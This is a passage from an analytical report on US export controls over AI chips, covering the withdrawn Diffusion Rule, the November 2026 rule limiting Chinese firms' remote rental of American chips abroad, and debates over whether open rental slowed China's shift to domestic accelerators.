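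On 13 May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply with the Diffusion Rule's main requirements, the Commerce Department said it would not enforce them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that this announcement was itself a rule, so the department should have sent it to Congress before it took effect. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in force, and advised exporters to keep checking their sales against it because the government has five years to bring a case.

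The November 2026 rule ended the uncertainty. It formally withdrew the Diffusion Rule, which BIS said "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Any country that changed its plans because of the quotas did so in the four months before BIS dropped the rule in May 2025, or later for fear that the rule would return. Malaysia and Indonesia clearly did not stop building. Sites in Johor and Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten months of 2026, seven times the two countries' combined basic quotas, although some of those chips might have qualified for the rule's exceptions. Malaysia's short-lived announcement of a project with Huawei chips came in the same month that BIS dropped the rule, so the timing doesn't show whether the quota prompted it.

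### The Gulf, India and the European Union

The threat of refusing licences gave the United States bargaining power in the Gulf. US licences for Nvidia and Cerebras, another American chip maker, to supply Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates reportedly required a dollar of investment in American AI infrastructure for every dollar spent at home. Such a condition less than doubles the cost, contrary to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, because the second dollar buys a data centre that can earn money. The added cost is any return the buyer gives up by not investing that dollar elsewhere, plus the difficulty of raising twice the capital. A country that accepts the condition gets new capacity at home and remains a customer of American chip makers.

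A Commerce Department draft rule of February 2026 offered quick approval for up to 1,000 GB300 chips. An organisation wanting 200,000 or more in one country would have had to invest in the United States, and its government would probably have had to give security assurances. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that the department withdrew the draft on 13 March and that an official called it preliminary. Governments still have reason to worry, because the department said in the November rule that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or by listing companies as restricted parties.

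India's largest announced investments come from companies that might one day cut off its cloud access. Google proposed $15 billion for AI data centres in October 2025, Microsoft outlined $17.5 billion by 2030 that December, and Amazon has committed $48 billion by 2030, according to an ICICI Securities report covered in Iran Herald's *India emerges as global data centre hub amid capacity crunch*. These total $80.5 billion, though Amazon's share also covers exports and other aims. The bank attributes the interest to shortages of data-centre capacity in America and Europe, a commercial motive. Google and Microsoft made their announcements after the United States had stopped enforcing the quotas, but the bank does not link the two.

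American-owned data centres in India give Indian customers shorter delays and perhaps lower prices, but little protection against losing service, because the owner can still refuse to serve them. The Indian government also subsidises GPU-hours for domestic users, which is closer to what a country afraid of losing access would do. The subsidised price is a poor measure of scarcity, however, because users' bills can fall while the market price rises.

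The European Union plans to spend about €30 billion on seven AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres. In November 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, presented the plan alongside a wider goal of technological sovereignty. If half the money went on B300 servers at $600,000 each, with one euro worth one dollar, the seven sites would hold 200,000 chips, or about 680,000 H100-equivalents. That is slightly less computing capacity than Johor and Batam added in ten months.

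Sovereignty in this sense depends on who owns the data centre and who makes its chips. An American cloud company could not shut out a European owner, as happened to new customers in Russia within two weeks. But if the gigafactories use Nvidia chips, replacing them will require American permission, or at least tolerance, each time. Russia's clouds have kept running on Nvidia hardware without either, though they pay twice the American price for a new server and are short of the best cards.

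The table covers the three questions for each case. A dash means that the evidence above does not show the answer, not that nothing changed.

| Place | What happened to access | Did prices rise? | Did capacity at home grow? | Did the hardware change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Amazon and Microsoft refused new contracts and chip sales stopped in 2022 | Ordinary cloud a little; new Nvidia servers cost twice the US price | Yes, fast from a small base | Mostly still Nvidia; Chinese chips in trials since 2026 |
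| Iran | Long-standing US sanctions | — | One reported site of 400 racks | Huawei equipment reported; accelerators — |
| Countries under the 2025 quotas | Limits announced but never enforced | — | Yes in Malaysia and Indonesia; elsewhere — | Still Nvidia in Malaysia; elsewhere — |
| Saudi Arabia and UAE | Licences, reportedly with conditions | Matching investment in the US reported; rents — | — | American chips licensed; other suppliers — |
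| India | None lost | — | $80.5 billion pledged by US companies; Indian-owned capacity — | — |
| European Union | None lost | — | Seven sites planned, about €30 billion | — |

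## Does leaving rental open slow the move to domestic chips?

Russian companies lost access to American clouds in 2022 and still mostly use Nvidia chips, partly because Chinese suppliers have few chips to spare. Chinese companies can buy from several domestic makers, so cheap access to Nvidia chips abroad may have given them a reason not to switch to domestic chips. If it did, the November rule will speed up the replacement of American chips in China. Supporters of the rule think renting did little to delay the switch and mainly helped Chinese developers build better models.

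### Two views of a rented chip

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, defended the first view before several House committees on 1 December 2026 (full text in CBS News, *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*). He argued that Washington has more say over who gets advanced technology when the rest of the world builds on American products. He said that restricting American suppliers "can give companies such as Huawei a protected home market", where they can grow and set rival standards. He compared this to 5G phone networks, where he thinks the United States let China take the lead.

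Egan and Heim (2023) had applied the argument to cloud access three years earlier, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They argued that developers who can easily rent American computing come to rely on American software and have less reason to write their own, and that a blanket ban would cost American companies market share while China concentrated on its own chips or found access elsewhere. Instead of a blanket ban, they proposed that cloud companies identify their largest customers, and that the government stop companies on its Entity List, a list of restricted parties, from renting above a threshold. The November rule also uses customer checks and a threshold, but its threshold is far below what a frontier model needs, and it covers every company with a Chinese parent.

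Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act argue that it is inconsistent to ban the sale of a chip but not its use. The advocacy group FDD Action calls this a "dangerous loophole" in its endorsement of the bill, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Mike Lawler, the bill's sponsor, has called cloud rental the "weakest link" in US controls, according to Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026).

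ChinaTalk's argument is about timing, because the rule takes away computing power that Chinese developers already use for their most advanced models. Tan describes a commercial version of this argument, in which Chinese companies rent American chips to match American models sooner, perhaps at lower cost, and then take those models' customers. David Feith notes in a Hudson Institute piece that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described limited access to advanced chips as a major constraint.

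Nvidia has a financial interest in the dispute. In July it said the bill could have "a material impact on our business", according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China AI access*. The share of its revenue billed to Singapore addresses rose from 8% to 22% in the years after the first controls, according to a JPMorgan report cited in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*, though billing addresses don't show where the chips went or who used them. Nvidia should lose little in the short run, because other customers want the chips it can no longer send to Johor.

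The longer-term motive is probably stronger. Miller argues in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem* that Nvidia prefers a world with many developers because a few dominant American ones would have great bargaining power over it. Some leading American developers are already moving to other suppliers or designing their own chips. JPMorgan put Nvidia's share of future computing agreements with leading AI developers at 39%, down from more than 80% in 2023–2025.

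Nvidia no longer opposes the restriction in public. On 30 November it said it was applying the new rules worldwide and that it supported legislation to give them a firmer legal basis, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Congress was investigating the company over chip smuggling at the time, so the announcement is weak evidence that its managers have changed their minds.

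### Switching off a rented chip

Egan and Heim point out that the United States can neither recall an exported chip nor control its use, whereas a cloud company can stop serving a customer at any time. Later events support them. A100s, which the United States stopped selling to China in October 2022, were still being rented out there four years later. By contrast, Oracle was able to cancel its Tencent lease in early November, after US officials expressed concerns and before BIS issued any rule.

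Cutting off a customer's access to rented chips doesn't undo what the customer has already made with them. Miller reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said Moonshot most likely trained part of Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips in Thailand. Moonshot has released the model for anyone to download, so cutting off its access now can only affect later models. A cutoff has more effect on inference, because a company that loses the chips serving its users also loses the service.

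Cutting off a customer also costs others money. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of South-East Asia's new computing power on five- to seven-year contracts, and landlords and lenders in Malaysia and Thailand relied on such contracts.

Some opponents of cloud controls say that individual customers rent too little to matter. Tan gives the example of INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, which Tan calls enough to fine-tune frontier models but orders of magnitude too few to train new ones. This seems too dismissive. Rough estimates from the study of hardware traces, 4,500 Blackwell chips for Kimi K3 and 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, suggest that INF Tech would have needed at most about twice as many chips as it had. Some customers also rent far more than INF Tech did. Tencent's $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company was for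 15,000 B200s.

### A threat that may work only once

Tan also explains why a government might leave rental open on purpose. Washington could quickly cut off Chinese companies if their AI became more threatening, but only once. Cutting them off too early would give up that threat for a small gain and encourage Beijing to replace American chips faster. Miller recalls that some analysts saw Chinese dependence on rented chips as possible leverage, but says the Trump administration did little to develop it.

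The threat of a cut-off loses force even if BIS waits to use it, because Chinese chips improve every year and Chinese developers finish more models on rented advanced chips. Customers who expect a cut-off also have a reason to prepare, as ByteDance did by stockpiling Nvidia chips in 2025. BIS could use the threat more than once, since it can loosen or tighten the rule through its licences. But a company that has lost access once will probably keep a domestic alternative ready even if BIS lets it rent again.

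The United States has used export controls as a bargaining tool before. In 2025 it extended them to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies. China responded with broad restrictions on rare earths, and both governments then suspended their measures for a year. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026), they then had a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would keep critical minerals flowing. The November rule strained that understanding, and China's foreign ministry promised "necessary measures". By Tan's figure, China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which gives it strong leverage of its own.

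Supporters of denying cloud access reply that open rental weakens America's other bargaining tool, its power to license chip sales. A Chinese company has little reason to want an H200 if it can rent a B300 in Malaysia. Beijing held back H200 imports while rental was still open, which fits this argument, although it also wanted to protect domestic chipmakers. If it now lets in the 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong, that would be evidence that rental had been making American licences less valuable.

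### Watching what customers do

A cloud company knows how much computing each customer uses because it bills for it. Egan and Heim regard this as an advantage over selling chips, whose use the United States cannot see. Tan adds that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from American cloud companies about foreigners abroad. The companies generally say they do not monitor what customers run, though they have the technical means.

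In practice, the US government seems to have learned little this way. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that the government cannot see what happens on commercial clouds, and that cloud companies have no binding duty to verify customers or pass on what they know. Chinese companies also rented mostly in other countries, which Tan thinks they preferred because American agencies can collect more information inside the United States. Kratsios could say only that Moonshot "most likely" used chips in Thailand, though officials may know more than they disclose.

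The argument would therefore support moving Chinese customers to clouds inside the United States, where the November rule still lets them rent, but it gives little reason to have left them in Johor. The rule may even help the government see who uses foreign data centres, because chip sellers must now obtain the data centres' customer records and give them to BIS on request.

### Other countries and leaks

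Customer checks cost money, and Tan reports a concern that foreign data centres will avoid them by buying Chinese accelerators. According to Fierce Network, Microsoft argued similarly against the Diffusion Rule in 2025, warning that a country that standardises on a Chinese AI platform will probably keep relying on it. By Tan's figures, co-location in South-East Asia should grow 42% faster than in the rest of the world over the next five to seven years, so chip choices there could have lasting effects.

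For now, Chinese makers cannot supply those data centres with many chips because they cannot meet demand at home. Since the rule, South-East Asian hosts have mostly looked for American tenants, who want Nvidia chips. Microsoft's concern will matter more if Huawei has chips to export in a few years. Freedom from American customer checks could then be one of Huawei's selling points.

Another objection is that companies can evade the controls. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, examined the code and papers that Tencent had released with its models. Two projects had used A100s or H100s, which US rules by then barred Tencent from buying, although it may have stockpiled some earlier. Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large, its best open model at the time, on H20s, which were then legal. In June 2026 US officials feared that Chinese companies had bought Blackwell servers through foreign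 subsidiaries, according to The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*. Tan notes that customers could also evade limits on renting by using shell companies or splitting a job among several data centres.

The more easily Chinese developers can get around the restrictions, the less the restrictions will delay them or push them towards Huawei. Smuggled Nvidia chips run CUDA just as rented ones do, so developers who use them are still relying on American technology. Tencent's engineers were still writing software for Nvidia hardware two years after the first controls because they could get enough of it in one form or another.

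### What happened while renting was open

After the first controls in October 2022, Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips abroad until November 2026. In early 2025 SemiAnalysis described ByteDance's access to foreign GPUs as "unfettered", and counted more than a million export-compliant accelerators that Nvidia and others had shipped to China. If access to American chips were enough to hold back domestic ones, Chinese chipmakers should have done poorly in this period.

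Renting did not stop Chinese companies from buying domestic chips, and domestic chipmakers grew quickly while rental was open. Gupta and colleagues noted in 2024 that production of Huawei's Ascend chips was accelerating, and Huawei will make about 1.5 million accelerators this year. Baidu had a training cluster of 30,000 of its own chips by April 2025. ByteDance, one of the heaviest users of rented chips abroad, also ordered $5.6 billion worth of Ascend chips.

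Nobody knows how fast domestic chips would have grown without renting. The ban on sales gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei throughout the period, and renting may have weakened that reason somewhat. But Huawei and its rivals could sell everything they made, and shortages of memory and factory capacity limited their output. More customers would at first have lengthened the queue and raised prices, and any new factories funded by the higher profits would have opened only years later.

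Renting probably had more effect on software. Chinese developers still tell the consultant Paul Triolo that they prefer Nvidia chips (Pak, 2026, *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*). They have used domestic chips widely for inference but seldom for pretraining large models, which they did on rented clusters. While the best engineers could train models in Johor, they had little reason to spend months debugging Huawei's CANN software. Gupta and colleagues expected software to be the biggest hurdle for Chinese hardware. Nvidia's argument is therefore plausible for training. Moonshot planned to ask Chinese chipmakers about training only after it had trouble getting foreign chips, which slightly supports the argument.

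Investors expected the rule to help chipmakers and hurt developers. On 17 November, the day after BIS released it, shares in the chip manufacturer SMIC rose by as much as 9%, while shares in the model developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by 6% to 7%. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, told Pak that Chinese chipmakers now "have the whole Chinese market".

### Beijing's own limits

Chinese chipmakers already had much of that market because Beijing had banned purchases of the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D in 2025 and held back the H200 this year. Tan writes that Beijing has required technology companies to use more domestic chips and was reportedly considering further limits on imports. According to an article in Lawfare, subsidies influence companies' choice of computing hardware so strongly that the decision has "a predetermined answer". Steven Hai of Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University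 told Pak that the current five-year plan emphasises home-grown innovation.

The protected home market that Huang warned about therefore existed before the rule. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, published in August 2026 by the New York research firm Rhodium Group, listed that market among China's structural advantages. American restrictions add to the protection, but lifting them would not remove it.

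Beijing's measures covered chips that companies bought for use in China, and large companies kept renting abroad while the measures were in force. Leasing in Malaysia was a way around both US and Chinese policies. It gave developers the best chips without putting foreign hardware into Chinese data centres, so Beijing may have seen little conflict with its own plans. Beijing has also eased its restrictions when domestic supply fell short, as it must have done for the 6000D. Its willingness to replace American chips does not seem to depend much on US policy, but how quickly it can do so depends on how many chips Chinese factories make.

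### Four developers compared

If renting keeps companies on Nvidia, heavy renters should have done less with domestic chips than other developers. Triolo told VOA how he divides the companies, which allows a rough check.

| Developer | Foreign rental | Work with Chinese chips | Reported effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Heavy | Plans to ask chipmakers about training | Gap between major releases could double |
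| Alibaba | Heavy | Designs its own and says it is training the next Qwen on them | May build less worldwide |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Lighter | Worked with Huawei; trained an image model on domestic chips | GLM-5.5, already late, may slip further |
| DeepSeek | Lighter | Failed to train R2 on Ascend; now serves users and is training V5 on it | None reported for V5 |

Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek fit the prediction, but Alibaba rented heavily and still built one of China's main accelerator businesses. Alibaba could afford to do both, while Moonshot is much smaller and depends on other companies' data centres. Size and money may explain their difference better than renting does.

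The companies also chose how much to rent. A developer may have rented abroad because its engineers found CANN too difficult, so slow progress with Ascend may have led to the renting. The lighter renters still used Nvidia chips. The hardware study matched DeepSeek's recent models to Blackwell chips, and DeepSeek's failure with R2 shows that starting early on domestic chips had drawbacks. Zhipu's shares fell slightly more than MiniMax's, so investors did not treat its work with Huawei as protection. The comparison covers four companies and relies on one analyst's view of how much each rented, so it can show only that a company can rent heavily and still do serious work on domestic chips.

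The rule is a better test because it takes rented chips away from companies that wanted to keep them. If Moonshot trains a large model on Chinese chips within a year or two, that would suggest renting had slowed its switch. If it waits for Nvidia chips instead, Chinese hardware was probably the obstacle. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects developers that have already adapted to have a head start. He thinks the gap with American models will widen at first, but that Chinese AI could become harder to cut off later.

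### How much faster Chinese chips would have to grow

Denying China access to American chips could reduce its computing power now and still increase it later, if domestic production grew enough as a result. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates how the two effects compare. In its more open scenario, Chinese companies rent American chips through large American clouds. In its strict scenario, the United States enforces the limits on renting, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. It models each scenario with both weak and strong growth in Chinese chip production.

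Rhodium gives its results as ratios of American to Chinese computing power. The table converts the 2030 ratios into the computing power available to Chinese companies for every 100 units in the United States.

| Policy | Weak growth in Chinese chips | Strong growth in Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|
| More open | 20 (a ratio of 5) | 33 (a ratio of 3) |
| Strict | 6 (a ratio of 17) | 20 (a ratio of 5) |

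Strict policy takes away about 14 units, and strong domestic growth adds about 14. The policy would therefore leave China no worse off in 2030 only if it alone turned weak domestic growth into strong growth. That seems unlikely, since Beijing was already pushing hard for domestic chips and the main shortages are of memory and factory capacity. China would also have less in the meantime: 8 units in 2027 under the strict policy, against 14 under the more open one. The strict scenario covers more than renting, so the November rule alone should have a smaller effect.

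By 2030, though, 20 units that depend mostly on Chinese factories would be worth more to Beijing than 20 units that Washington could switch off. How much this matters depends partly on what AI can do by then. Rhodium traces the dispute to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and others who favour strict controls think that the United States has a short time to use its lead, and that it can slow its own development for safety only if China slows down too. If they are right, delaying China by even a few months now could justify a more independent Chinese chip industry later. Huang and his allies expect AI research to speed up gradually, as it has so far, which would make the years after 2030 matter more.
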